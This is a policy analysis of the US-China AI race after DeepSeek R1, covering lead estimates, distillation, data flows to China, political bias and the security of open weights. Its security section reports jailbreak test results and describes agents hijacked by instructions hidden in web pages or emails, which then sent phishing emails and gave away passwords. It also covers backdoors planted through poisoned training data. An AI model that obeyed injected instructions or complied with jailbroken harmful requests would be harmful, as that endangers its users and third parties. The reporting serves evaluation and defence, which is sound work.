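Many people in Washington took R1 as a reason to build AI faster. A cheap, open model from a rival could speed up a race in three ways. It makes the leader's advantage look smaller, so the leader hurries. It lowers the cost of entry, so more companies join. It also shows that followers can copy the leader, who then has to keep improving to stay ahead. But copying could also slow a race, because a company that expects rivals to copy its work has less reason to invest.

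Writers at both CSIS and CSET described all three effects, but they didn't all want the United States to speed up.

| Writer | What R1 showed, in their view | What they favored |
|---|---|---|
| Atalan, CSIS | The gap was narrower than assumed, small companies could build on open models, and each country's advances helped the other | Investment in AI infrastructure and open models |
| Allen, CSIS | The gap had narrowed a lot, and copying made secrets a poor source of advantage | Using the time that export controls had bought to reach human-level AI first |
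| Toner, CSET | China was following quickly but was not ahead | Keeping and enforcing the controls |
| Corrigan and Bresnick, CSET | China was closer than people thought, and efficiency offered another way forward | Less faith in chip restrictions |
| Hannas and Chang, CSET | China could innovate as well as acquire foreign technology | Selective protection alongside collaboration |

Atalan had the most to say about the cost of entry. He wrote in his CSIS commentary that start-ups could now build on a proven model instead of training their own, and he proposed tax credits or faster depreciation for companies that invest in open models. He expected this to produce mostly smaller, specialized applications. That kind of competition brings few new companies to the frontier, where models have kept growing. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters,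 according to Shen (2026) in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. That is about four times as many as V3.

R1 did change which companies published their weights. Several Chinese labs followed DeepSeek's example, and Baidu cited DeepSeek when it gave up its commitment to closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Meanwhile, Meta, previously the main American champion of open models, was backing away from them. Atalan had recommended that the United States build the stronger open ecosystem, but over the next two years China did more to build one.

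### The Sputnik dispute

Atalan rejected Marc Andreessen's comparison of R1 to Sputnik for two reasons. The Soviet Union built its satellite largely without American help, while DeepSeek used American-designed chips and drew on American research. Launching the first satellite was a single achievement, whereas AI developers keep improving on one another's work. But Atalan wrote that R1 was not a Sputnik moment "yet", and that the next Chinese breakthrough could be one if Washington did not invest more in AI, encourage open models and overhaul its export controls.

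The "yet" is hard to reconcile with his reasons. A better Chinese model trained on Nvidia chips would depend on American technology just as R1 did, and the race would be just as continuous. By his reasoning, the closest equivalent to Sputnik would be a leading model trained on Chinese chips. DeepSeek's reported plan to train V5 on Huawei hardware comes closer to that than R1 did, and the export controls are part of the reason for it.

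Toner made a simpler objection, telling Goldman that DeepSeek was a "fast follower, not leading the pack". She said Chinese labs had less computing power and a disadvantage in talent, though restrictive American immigration policy helped China recruit. The timing of R1 supports her. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that a publicly available closed model had reached R1's score 130 days before R1 came out. That was in mid-September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1.

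Huw Roberts, an associate fellow at the Royal United Services Institute, also saw few parallels with Sputnik. In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, he took a genuine Sputnik moment to mean that China had surpassed American capabilities, and described two ways it could happen. Chinese companies might put cheap models to better use across the economy, so that Americans slowly realized they had chosen the wrong approach. Or Chinese researchers might succeed with a different kind of AI, such as systems modeled on the brain, while American companies spent everything on making their existing models bigger. R1 fit neither case, since DeepSeek was pursuing the same kind of AI as OpenAI.

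All three were right about who was ahead, but a race can speed up even if nobody has been overtaken. Sputnik led to the creation of NASA because Americans believed they had fallen behind, and a mistaken belief could have had the same effect.

The alarm of January 2025 returned in July 2026 with Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Until then, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that the US led by six to twelve months. Shen cited analysts who thought the gap could now be down to "weeks". But when Moonshot published K3's weights later that month, the model was 95 days behind by Raschka's measure, so the headline was wrong about AI in general, even though K3 had won at front-end coding.

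### Allen's race to AGI

Allen's argument for speed concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In his CSIS report, he concluded that American companies were still likely to develop it first, but he expected a lead of a year or two at most, however strict the chip controls. China's own chips were still much worse than Nvidia's for training, so the controls had given the United States time "to win the race to AGI" and then use that victory to build more durable advantages.

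Allen didn't explain how a short lead would become a lasting one, and his evidence suggests it might not. He quoted Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who thought a lab that had the basic idea of o1 could probably replicate it in a few months. If China could copy AGI as quickly, winning the race would give the United States only a few months' advantage.

His best answer is that a country that copies a model still needs chips to run it. He quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, who said that anyone with an Einstein would still want more copies of him. If both countries had AGI, the one with more chips could run far more copies of it. This is plausible, but it makes the number of chips matter more than the date of the breakthrough, so it is a better argument for controlling chips than for hurrying.

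By that standard, the American lead was much larger than a year or two suggests. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Those shares are based on where the chips are located, so China's share excludes the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

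A lead in AGI might also grow if AGI sped up AI research, which would give the winner a reason to hurry that Allen did not spell out. (Nor did he discuss whether people could control such a system.)

### Distillation and the comparison with medicines

OpenAI told the New York Times on January 29, 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". Allen found the evidence "quite strong", mainly because early DeepSeek models had identified themselves as ChatGPT. OpenAI had not published its own evidence. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek later told the reviewers of its Nature paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though its base model had learned from web pages that contained AI-generated text.

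Outsiders can distill a model only by training on its answers. This is weaker than the methods labs use on their own models, which need access to a model's internals. Some companies also hide their models' reasoning so that rivals can train only on the final answers. DeepSeek published R1's reasoning and weights, so anyone could distill it.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 97.3 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 percent, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9 percent. On a harder mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8 percent and the smallest model only 28.9 percent, so MATH alone would overstate how much of R1's ability the smallest model retained.

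In Allen's worst case, AI research is expensive to do and cheap to copy, so the industry resembles drug development without patents. Patents normally give the inventor of a drug 20 years to recover the money spent on research. Without them, Allen wrote, perhaps only governments and charities would pay for research, and they would probably spend much less.

This argument about incentives implies a slower race. If copying were that easy, American companies should have cut their spending on new models after R1, but Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon planned to spend more. They may have doubted that rivals could copy them so cheaply, or thought that even a few months' lead was worth paying for.

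The comparison also fails because a lab that distills a model can't skip most of the research, as a company that copies a drug can. Epoch AI found that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, still used much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. It guessed that distillation could reduce the computing power a lab needs several-fold. That would not close the gap with Anthropic, which in 2025 spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

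Drugs also stay useful for decades, while a copied model is out of date within months. A drug company has to sell its product to earn anything from it, and any competent chemist can then analyze it. But an AI company can restrict its best model to selected customers, or use it only for its own research, so that outsiders can't query the model to distill it.

American labs have nonetheless reported more distillation since R1. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens this way. Other developers have distilled R1 with around 4 billion tokens, so 100 billion would be enough to make a real difference. The accusation comes from a competitor, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the Chinese models' quality came from Claude.

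Later results suggest that models distilled from others have weaknesses. In 2026, The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was far behind American models at exploiting software flaws. That would fit Epoch AI's warning that distilled models can do well on particular tests but worse in general.

Epoch AI's analysis also suggests that Americans had limited reason to fear copying. Distillation helps a lab catch up, but to get ahead, the lab has to discover something its rivals don't know. If DeepSeek succeeded mainly by copying, Allen was right to expect a short American lead, but R1 was poor evidence that the United States might lose the race.

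### Hannas and Chang's alternative

Hannas and Chang also started from the movement of technology to China, but they reached a different conclusion. Since they thought embargoes made Chinese scientists more inventive, they wanted Washington to protect particular technologies while continuing to work with Chinese researchers. CSET's summary of their op-ed lists six measures:

- Recognize that the organizations through which China acquires technology are known, or that investigators could identify them.
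- Set clear legal limits on what researchers may share, and explain them to foreigners who are thinking of working or studying in the United States.
- Offer skilled foreign researchers a faster route to citizenship if they respect rules on proprietary technology.
- Make people in China's talent programs and technology-acquisition networks register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a law on people who act for foreign interests.
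- Require recipients of government contracts to report professional contacts with China and travel there, ideally in advance.
- Treat all of this as a way to gain time, and build up American science and technology "to avoid a zero-sum struggle".

They agreed with Allen that ideas leak. Allen concluded that Washington should protect hardware because it couldn't protect secrets, but they doubted that restricting hardware would work and thought the government could stop some leaks.

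Their measures would have had little effect on DeepSeek. Allen described its technical team as educated almost entirely in China, so a faster path to American citizenship would have affected few of them. Epoch AI found that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions already stay. A lab can distill a model over the internet without joining a talent program or sending anyone abroad. The rule on reporting contacts might have covered Liang's meetings with OpenAI employees in San Francisco, but only if OpenAI held a government contract.

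The last measure Hannas and Chang wanted, a stronger American science base, is the most important and the hardest to tell apart from racing. They meant it to help the two countries avoid a zero-sum struggle. But officials in Beijing would see more American spending on AI research and might respond as they would to a race.

### Whether a closer contest favors a truce

Goldstein and Salib (2025), two scholars outside both centers, argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that Washington had drawn the wrong lesson from a shrinking lead. They asked readers to imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. In their view, someone with a lead of nine and a half miles should run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race.

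A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that winning is worth W, losing costs L, and a truce leaves both sides as they are. A country whose chance of winning is p gains from racing only if

p × W > (1 − p) × L

If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, a country prefers racing to a truce only if its chance of winning is above 75 percent. A country with a large lead might have those odds, but two equal rivals would not. Both prefer a truce only while each has between a 25 and a 75 percent chance of winning, so a shrinking American lead could make a truce possible for the first time.

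The result depends on how bad it is to lose. If winning would help a country more than losing would hurt it, two equal rivals should both race. Goldstein and Salib assume that governments fear domination more than they want to dominate. That seems reasonable, but R1 could not show it.

They also allowed an exception for races with momentum, in which each step ahead is worth more than the one before. A country whose AI is 5 percent better might gain 5 percent of world output, while one whose AI is 10 percent better might gain 20 percent. In such a race, the leading country should push harder. They thought this was the right model if AI eventually speeds up economic growth or its own development.

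Allen's argument fits this exception. He thought the United States was ahead and could use AGI to build more durable advantages. Goldstein and Salib also thought China was still behind, because OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, a few weeks before R1. Their case for a truce was therefore about what Washington should do if the two countries became tied.

So the disagreement is mostly about how strong the momentum is. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that AI's help with AI research was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected this to change within a few years. If it does, a lead of a few months could start to grow, which would make Allen's case for racing much stronger. Goldstein and Salib have the better argument if followers keep copying each advance within months, because then no lead is worth much.

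A truce also has to be possible. They proposed a joint laboratory with the world's best models, an American and a Chinese chief executive, and equal control for both governments. Each government would need to know that the other was not secretly building better models. They cited as a precedent New START, the nuclear treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's weapons, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

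DeepSeek made this problem worse, because a lab that trains a good model on 2,048 chips is easier to hide than one that needs 200,000. Goldstein and Salib replied that the same methods would produce a much better model on a huge cluster, so the most powerful systems would still need data centers too big to hide. Being able to spot those data centers helps only if inspectors can also find out what each one is doing.

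### The lead in late 2026

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from about two months to about eight. They differ partly because they compare different models and test different abilities.

Raschka used an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

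The gap in hacking ability is wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's combined measure of cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on a wide range of skills in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

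| Who measured it | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Leading open-weight and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
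| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro and the frontier, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |

All of these are consistent with Allen's forecast that the lead would not exceed a year or two, though a forecast that loose was fairly likely to hold. They support Toner's view more directly. Every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, by Epoch AI's count, and Chinese labs have continued to follow closely.

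*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed the frontier by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not. The analysis also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, but Raschka's figures put Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro closer to the frontier than R1 had been. So it isn't clear whether R1 was a high point for open models or an early step in a longer trend.

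Only the last row of the table compares the best models of the two countries. The other rows compare open-weight models with closed or frontier ones, which is a different comparison because companies in both countries release both open and closed models. Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, but that lag doesn't measure how far behind China was.

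The two gaps can differ even for a single model. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) but didn't publish the weights until November 4. A Chinese company had therefore matched Fable 5.1 after 52 days, while the public waited 64 days to download a model that good. If a Chinese lab never published its best model, comparisons of open and closed models would make the American lead look larger than it was.

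Models that companies withhold from the public distort both measures. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025, so a count of public models left it out when R1 appeared. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about five months later GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks on its own. Anyone counting only publicly sold models would have measured from a later date and found a shorter lead.

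Raschka warned that labs' private models may have reached the scores he used before their public models did. This applies to both Chinese and American labs, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than three months.

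## DeepSeek's open weights as a security and safety concern

Some analysts worried about R1 even if it trailed the best models by several months, because it could still help a criminal or leak a company's secrets. Their warnings often mixed four separate problems: DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China, R1 will answer most harmful requests if the user words them cleverly, nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, and the model tends to repeat the Chinese government's positions on political subjects.

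These problems arise in different places. People can use R1 through DeepSeek's own app, website or programming interface (API), or they can run a downloaded copy on a computer that DeepSeek can't access.

| Concern | DeepSeek's own service | A downloaded copy of R1 | Open-weight models in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data goes to China | Yes | No, unless it runs on Chinese servers | No, with the same exception |
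| Weak refusals | Yes | Yes | Varies, but users can remove any model's safety training |
| No recall | No, DeepSeek can change or close the service | Yes | Yes |
| Political bias | Yes, from the model and from added filters | Yes, from the model | Depends on the developer |

### The app and the model

The case against the app is the easiest to document. Pearl, Brock and Kumar pointed out in their CSIS commentary that DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where companies must cooperate with the intelligence agencies. The login page also contained code linked to China Mobile, which the United States had banned over its ties to the Chinese military. South Korea's data protection authority later found that DeepSeek had sent the personal information of more than a million South Koreans to China without their consent (Bômont and Rühlig, *Challenging US dominance*, 2025). DeepSeek could hardly refuse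 a request from Chinese intelligence for users' data, though none of this shows that the agencies have read it.

People can send data to DeepSeek through its API without opening its app. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, warned that American start-ups were building products on the API (Fedasiuk, *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, 2026). A request to V3 can carry up to 100,000 words, which might include a customer's documents or a company's private code. A downloaded copy running on American hardware, however, sends nothing to China. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in August 2026, concedes this, though it argues for restricting Chinese models.

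Most of the government bans fit this concern, because they cover the app or official devices. Virginia, Texas and New York had adopted bans by April 2026, according to Fedasiuk, while Congress had not passed two bills that would keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies.

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". The committee found that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, slanted its answers to match Party propaganda, had very probably distilled American models, and appeared to use restricted Nvidia chips. Its findings left out the two problems that matter most for misuse, which are how DeepSeek's models handle harmful requests and the fact that released weights cannot be recalled.

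Political bias in DeepSeek's answers comes from both the service and the model. Dyos reported in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (2025) that DeepSeek's chatbot deflected a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989. It accurately answered a reworded question about "Tank Man", the protester who stood in front of the tanks, so the information was evidently in the model. Just Security attributed most of the censorship to filters DeepSeek had added to its service, though some remained in the downloadable model.

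Bômont and Rühlig went too far when they wrote that censorship applied only to the online version. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models, according to Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that these copies repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The test used 190 political questions in English and Chinese, according to iHLS.

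The amount of bias can depend on the language, so someone testing only in English could easily miss most of it. When CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, its answers agreed with about 26 percent of Party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

Bias may also affect nonpolitical work such as coding. Just Security reports that the security company CrowdStrike found R1 up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned a subject the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This doesn't show that anyone intended the effect, since training a model to avoid certain subjects can have side effects.

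### What the Cisco test measured

Pearl, Brock and Kumar based their claim that R1 lacked safeguards mainly on a test by the networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a standard collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. They used a program to search for a jailbreak, a way to get past the model's refusals, for each request. They set the model to give its least random answers, and people helped check the results. The test cost less than $50.

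R1 gave in on all 50 requests, as Pearl, Brock and Kumar reported. GPT-4o blocked only 14 percent of the harmful prompts and Google's Gemini 36 percent. Pearl, Brock and Kumar gave those rates as 86 and 64 percent, but ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* shows that these figures are the shares of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Requests blocked, out of 50 |
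|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 96% | 2 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 86% | 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 64% | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 36% (26% in ITPro) | 32 (or 37) |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 26% | 37 |

The 36 percent for Claude follows from SecurityWeek, which gives that as the lowest rate among the models other than R1 and o1.

With the correct figures, the test does not support the contrast that Pearl, Brock and Kumar drew between careful Western companies and a careless Chinese one. GPT-4o is a closed American model, and its result was much closer to R1's than to o1-preview's. Fifty requests are also too few to show a real difference between R1 and Llama. A model that blocks 4 percent of such requests, as Llama did, would block none of 50 about one time in eight.

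Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have weakened its model's safety. ITPro noted that there was no direct evidence for this, and o1-preview, also a reasoning model, resisted attacks better than GPT-4o. Cisco sells a product that tests models in a similar way, so it stood to gain from an alarming result. It also counted an attack as successful if the model complied with the request, whether or not the answer would have been useful to a criminal.

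Pearl, Brock and Kumar also cited a research finding that DeepSeek was 11 times more likely than other models to be exploited by cybercriminals. This is hard to reconcile with Cisco's results, in which R1 failed less than four times as often as the most resistant model. In any case, a laboratory test can't measure how often criminals choose a particular model.

### Evidence of criminal use

As evidence of actual crimes, Pearl, Brock and Kumar cited the security company Check Point, which they said had confirmed that criminal networks were using DeepSeek to make infostealers, programs that steal passwords and payment data. But Check Point's *CPR Finds Threat Actors Already Leveraging DeepSeek and Qwen to Develop Malicious Content* attributes the infostealers to Alibaba's Qwen. A Check Point analyst also named Qwen when he described such a case in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Eye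 DeepSeek, Alibaba LLMs for Malware Development*.

Check Point found that criminals were sharing jailbreaks for DeepSeek and discussing how to use it to get around banks' fraud checks. They also used it, together with ChatGPT and Qwen, to improve scripts for sending spam. Pearl, Brock and Kumar misreported the discussions about banks as completed thefts.

According to Check Point's *AI Security Report 2025* (2025), criminals still used the American tools ChatGPT and OpenAI's API most, but were starting to turn to DeepSeek and Qwen because these models were free and had few restrictions.

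Pearl, Brock and Kumar's concern that AI would help people with little skill has stronger support. Check Point tested ransomware that a "not very technical" criminal had made with AI, and it worked. Later evidence also involves open models, though again Qwen rather than DeepSeek. Fedasiuk reported that Google had found malware that uses Qwen models to write new code during a break-in.

### Later tests of DeepSeek's models

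CAISI compared R1, its updated version R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with the American models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

By September 2025, the contrast that Pearl, Brock and Kumar had drawn from misread figures was real. Cisco's earlier test used different models, requests and attacks, so comparing the results wouldn't measure how much American models had improved since then. The American group included gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI had published, which suggests that a model can be released openly without having weak refusals.

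CAISI also tested agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or email that it reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on the best American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. Unlike jailbreaks, which endanger other people, hijacking endangers the people who use DeepSeek. In February 2025 Alex Stamos, SentinelOne's security chief, told Semafor that the risks of the weights themselves would stay mostly theoretical until companies gave models more control over computer systems, which many companies have since done.

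DeepSeek's next major model refused more harmful requests but was no harder to jailbreak. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, but three simple attacks through DeepSeek's own API succeeded at least 98 percent of the time in every area tested, including weapons and cyberattacks. One of them, a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, still worked unchanged. V4-Pro remained nearly as capable after a jailbreak as before.

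Jailbreak success rates are a poor guide to safety. Cisco's own *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) found that the ranking of closed models changed when attackers could continue a conversation instead of sending a single message. For an open-weight model, even a perfect score would give limited assurance, because users can train the refusals out of it. It is more useful to know how much the model could help an attacker once the refusals are gone.

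CAISI came closer to measuring that in its May 2026 evaluation of V4-Pro, which covered ability and cost. It estimated that V4-Pro would solve 32 percent of a set of difficult hacking exercises. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, also solved 32 percent, and GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent. V4-Pro was therefore much less useful to attackers than the best closed model, but they could use it without supervision.

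### Haste and the Communist Party

Pearl, Brock and Kumar wrote that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak because it had sacrificed protections "for the sake of the CCP's desire for speed and influence". They gave no evidence that the Party had set DeepSeek's schedule or discouraged it from working on safety.

Allen's CSIS report makes the claim less likely. It describes DeepSeek as a laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, used the fund's chips and was led by its founder. Such a company can neglect safety for ordinary reasons, such as a small staff or a wish to publish before its rivals. One reader commented under Cisco's report that a team making an open model would naturally spend very little time on safety controls.

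Allen's history doesn't rule out political pressure, since any Chinese company has to consider what the government wants. The House committee cited research showing that social media accounts linked to China celebrated R1 when it came out. That suggests the government was pleased with R1, but not that it had hurried DeepSeek.

If the Party's haste were the main cause, Chinese models should be reliably weaker than others, but the evidence is mixed. Llama did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test. Publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests, and CAISI judged the model probably more robust than other open-weight models. However, Just Security describes Chinese safeguards as consistently weak, citing CAISI's finding that one DeepSeek model agreed to every request for help with hacking and online scams.

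Fedasiuk noted that Beijing requires companies to censor answers that threaten "social stability", yet their models remain far more willing than American ones to help with cyberattacks or dangerous chemicals. Developers may have put their effort into the restrictions their government enforces, which could explain such a pattern better than haste does.

### Testing models or banning them

Pearl, Brock and Kumar wanted the federal government to keep a narrow role in testing models for cybersecurity risks, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or another agency. The Trump administration kept such a role, and CAISI, part of NIST, tested R1 within a week of its release. But Commerce Department leaders then left the results unpublished for months, according to the Just Security article, whose author led AI diplomacy at the State Department at the time.

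By August 2026 CAISI had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models. NIST also lists a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute, which Just Security identifies as a test of Kimi K3. Companies have disclosed less about their testing, and Microsoft was the only major cloud provider to say publicly that it had tested a Chinese model, R1, before offering it. Microsoft now states in its customer documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly.

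This proposal is still sound, even though much of the evidence for it was wrong. If analysts at a leading research center could misread a test result as its opposite, the government had good reason to run its own tests and publish them in full. Those tests would also need to include American models, as CAISI's did in 2025, to show whether a weakness was specific to DeepSeek.

Pearl, Brock and Kumar also asked Trump to declare DeepSeek a significant threat to national security and ban it under the TikTok law. That law covers apps controlled by foreign adversaries, so a ban could stop much of the flow of Americans' data to China. But it would do little to stop malware, the subject of much of their commentary, because criminals can download the weights and ignore the ban.

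A ban on the weights themselves would be very hard to enforce. Fedasiuk noted that dozens of sites offered copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, and that a broad ban could also cover thousands of models that unaffiliated developers had built from them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts more than 200,000 text-generating models. In August 2026 the US government was still considering what restrictions to place on Chinese models.

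Pearl, Brock and Kumar suggested that other countries adopt a broader rule and prohibit any AI model that failed to take safety into account. If regulators had used Cisco's test, almost any passing grade that excluded R1 would have excluded Llama too, and a passing grade of 50 percent would also have excluded GPT-4o and Gemini. Pearl, Brock and Kumar also suggested considering whether a model's home country can demand a company's cooperation without legal process, which would single out China much more clearly. But that criterion makes much more sense for an app that collects data than for a file that people run on their own machines.

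Fedasiuk proposed letting American cloud providers host a model only if it reached a minimum score on standard safety tests, including tests of jailbreak resistance. Just Security also recommended testing standards, followed by restrictions on American hosts under the Commerce Department's powers over foreign technology. Either approach would make unsafe models less convenient to use. It could also push some users toward private machines, where nobody can add filters or monitor them the way cloud companies can.

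### The case for open weights

Atalan mostly saw R1's open release as an opportunity for American start-ups. In his CSIS commentary, he noted that open-source software was already in more than 96 percent of civil and military codebases, and expected open AI models to strengthen American technology in the same way. He did not discuss misuse. As a safety measure, he recommended government-funded testing for bias, which he thought would build public trust and help American AI sell.

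The comparison with software is weak because programmers can read open-source code to look for anything malicious, but they can't read billions of numerical weights that way. Fedasiuk cited research showing that as few as 250 poisoned documents in a model's training data can create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when someone enters a particular trigger. Users who don't know the trigger may never find the backdoor. No one has reported one in R1, but being able to download the weights doesn't prove that they are safe.

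Atalan took more account of the risks when he wrote with Reynolds and Jensen. Their CSIS study mentions the fear that open models could help people make bioweapons and describes openness as useful "but at the cost of security".

CSET's summary of Bansemer and Miller's report on R1 concentrates on competition and chips. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, which Miller published with Hoffmann and Gelles in October 2025, reviews about 550 papers that mentioned one of eight families of open models and finds 258 cases in which researchers needed the weights. For comparison, it also examines 137 papers that used closed models.

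They sorted the uses into eight kinds. Five were possible only with the weights, including compressing a model and combining it with another. Two more, training a model further for a particular task and examining its internal workings, mostly required the weights. Examining the internal workings matters for safety because it can reveal things that the model's answers don't. The eighth was prompting, or studying a model through its answers, which was nearly all that researchers did with closed models.

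Miller and colleagues did not try to weigh these benefits against misuse. They studied papers from 2019 to 2024, so R1 was not included, and most of the models covered had 7 to 70 billion parameters, far fewer than R1. Researchers could therefore keep many of these benefits even if companies withheld the weights of their most capable models. But they could not examine those models directly, and dangerous abilities are likely to appear in them first.

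Neither center had a settled position for or against open models. An earlier CSET explainer called the idea of two opposing camps an oversimplification. Before R1, the Biden administration had decided against restricting open model weights, as CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* explains. The administration thought there was too little evidence to tell whether the added risks of open weights outweighed their benefits.

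The Commerce Department's NTIA, which advises on communications policy, recommended instead that the government watch for warning signs. One was the abilities of the best closed models, which open models were likely to match within months or years. R1 did so within months. By that standard, the government should decide whether an ability is too dangerous for open release when a closed model first shows it, because deciding after the weights are out is too late.

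### DeepSeek's advice in foreign-policy crises

Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan examined the risk that officials might take bad advice from a model. Their CSIS Futures Lab had built a benchmark on foreign-policy decisions, including escalation, alliances and intervention. For escalation, they compared how forceful the models' recommendations were in more than 400 crises modeled on a database of real military disputes between states. They added DeepSeek's V3 to results for seven earlier models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2 72B and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

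V3 was about as hawkish as Gemini, Qwen2 and the smaller Llama, and significantly more hawkish than GPT-4o and Claude. It did not stand out in the other areas. The three researchers described its hawkishness as a tendency "seen in other Chinese LLMs like Qwen2", but Gemini and Llama are American, so the results give little reason to connect that tendency with China.

They were also troubled that V3 gave more hawkish advice to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China. Every model in the study did this, and V3's pattern was indistinguishable from those of Gemini and the larger Llama. The cause is more likely to be something common to the models' training, such as English-language writing about Western powers' wars, than Chinese influence.

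A statistically significant difference can be small. If two models each answer 400 yes-or-no questions and say yes about half the time, a gap of seven percentage points is statistically significant, but it may not be large enough to change an official's decision.

Multiple-choice questions make models easy to compare, because each model gets the same situation and the same options. Real analysts would more likely ask open questions, supply their own intelligence and argue with the answer. A model that picks the most forceful option from a list might suggest mediation if asked an open question, and a small change in wording might change its choice. There is often no correct answer, since a forceful response may sometimes prevent a war. A better test of real use would compare officials' decisions in the same crisis game with and without each model.

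The results support the researchers' main recommendation, that governments test any model before using it for such work and train it further with the help of experts. Miller and colleagues found that the companies behind closed models generally allow only limited further training, so an agency that followed this advice would have a practical reason to choose an open-weight model, though not necessarily a Chinese one.

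## Whether DeepSeek strengthened competition framings over frontier safety

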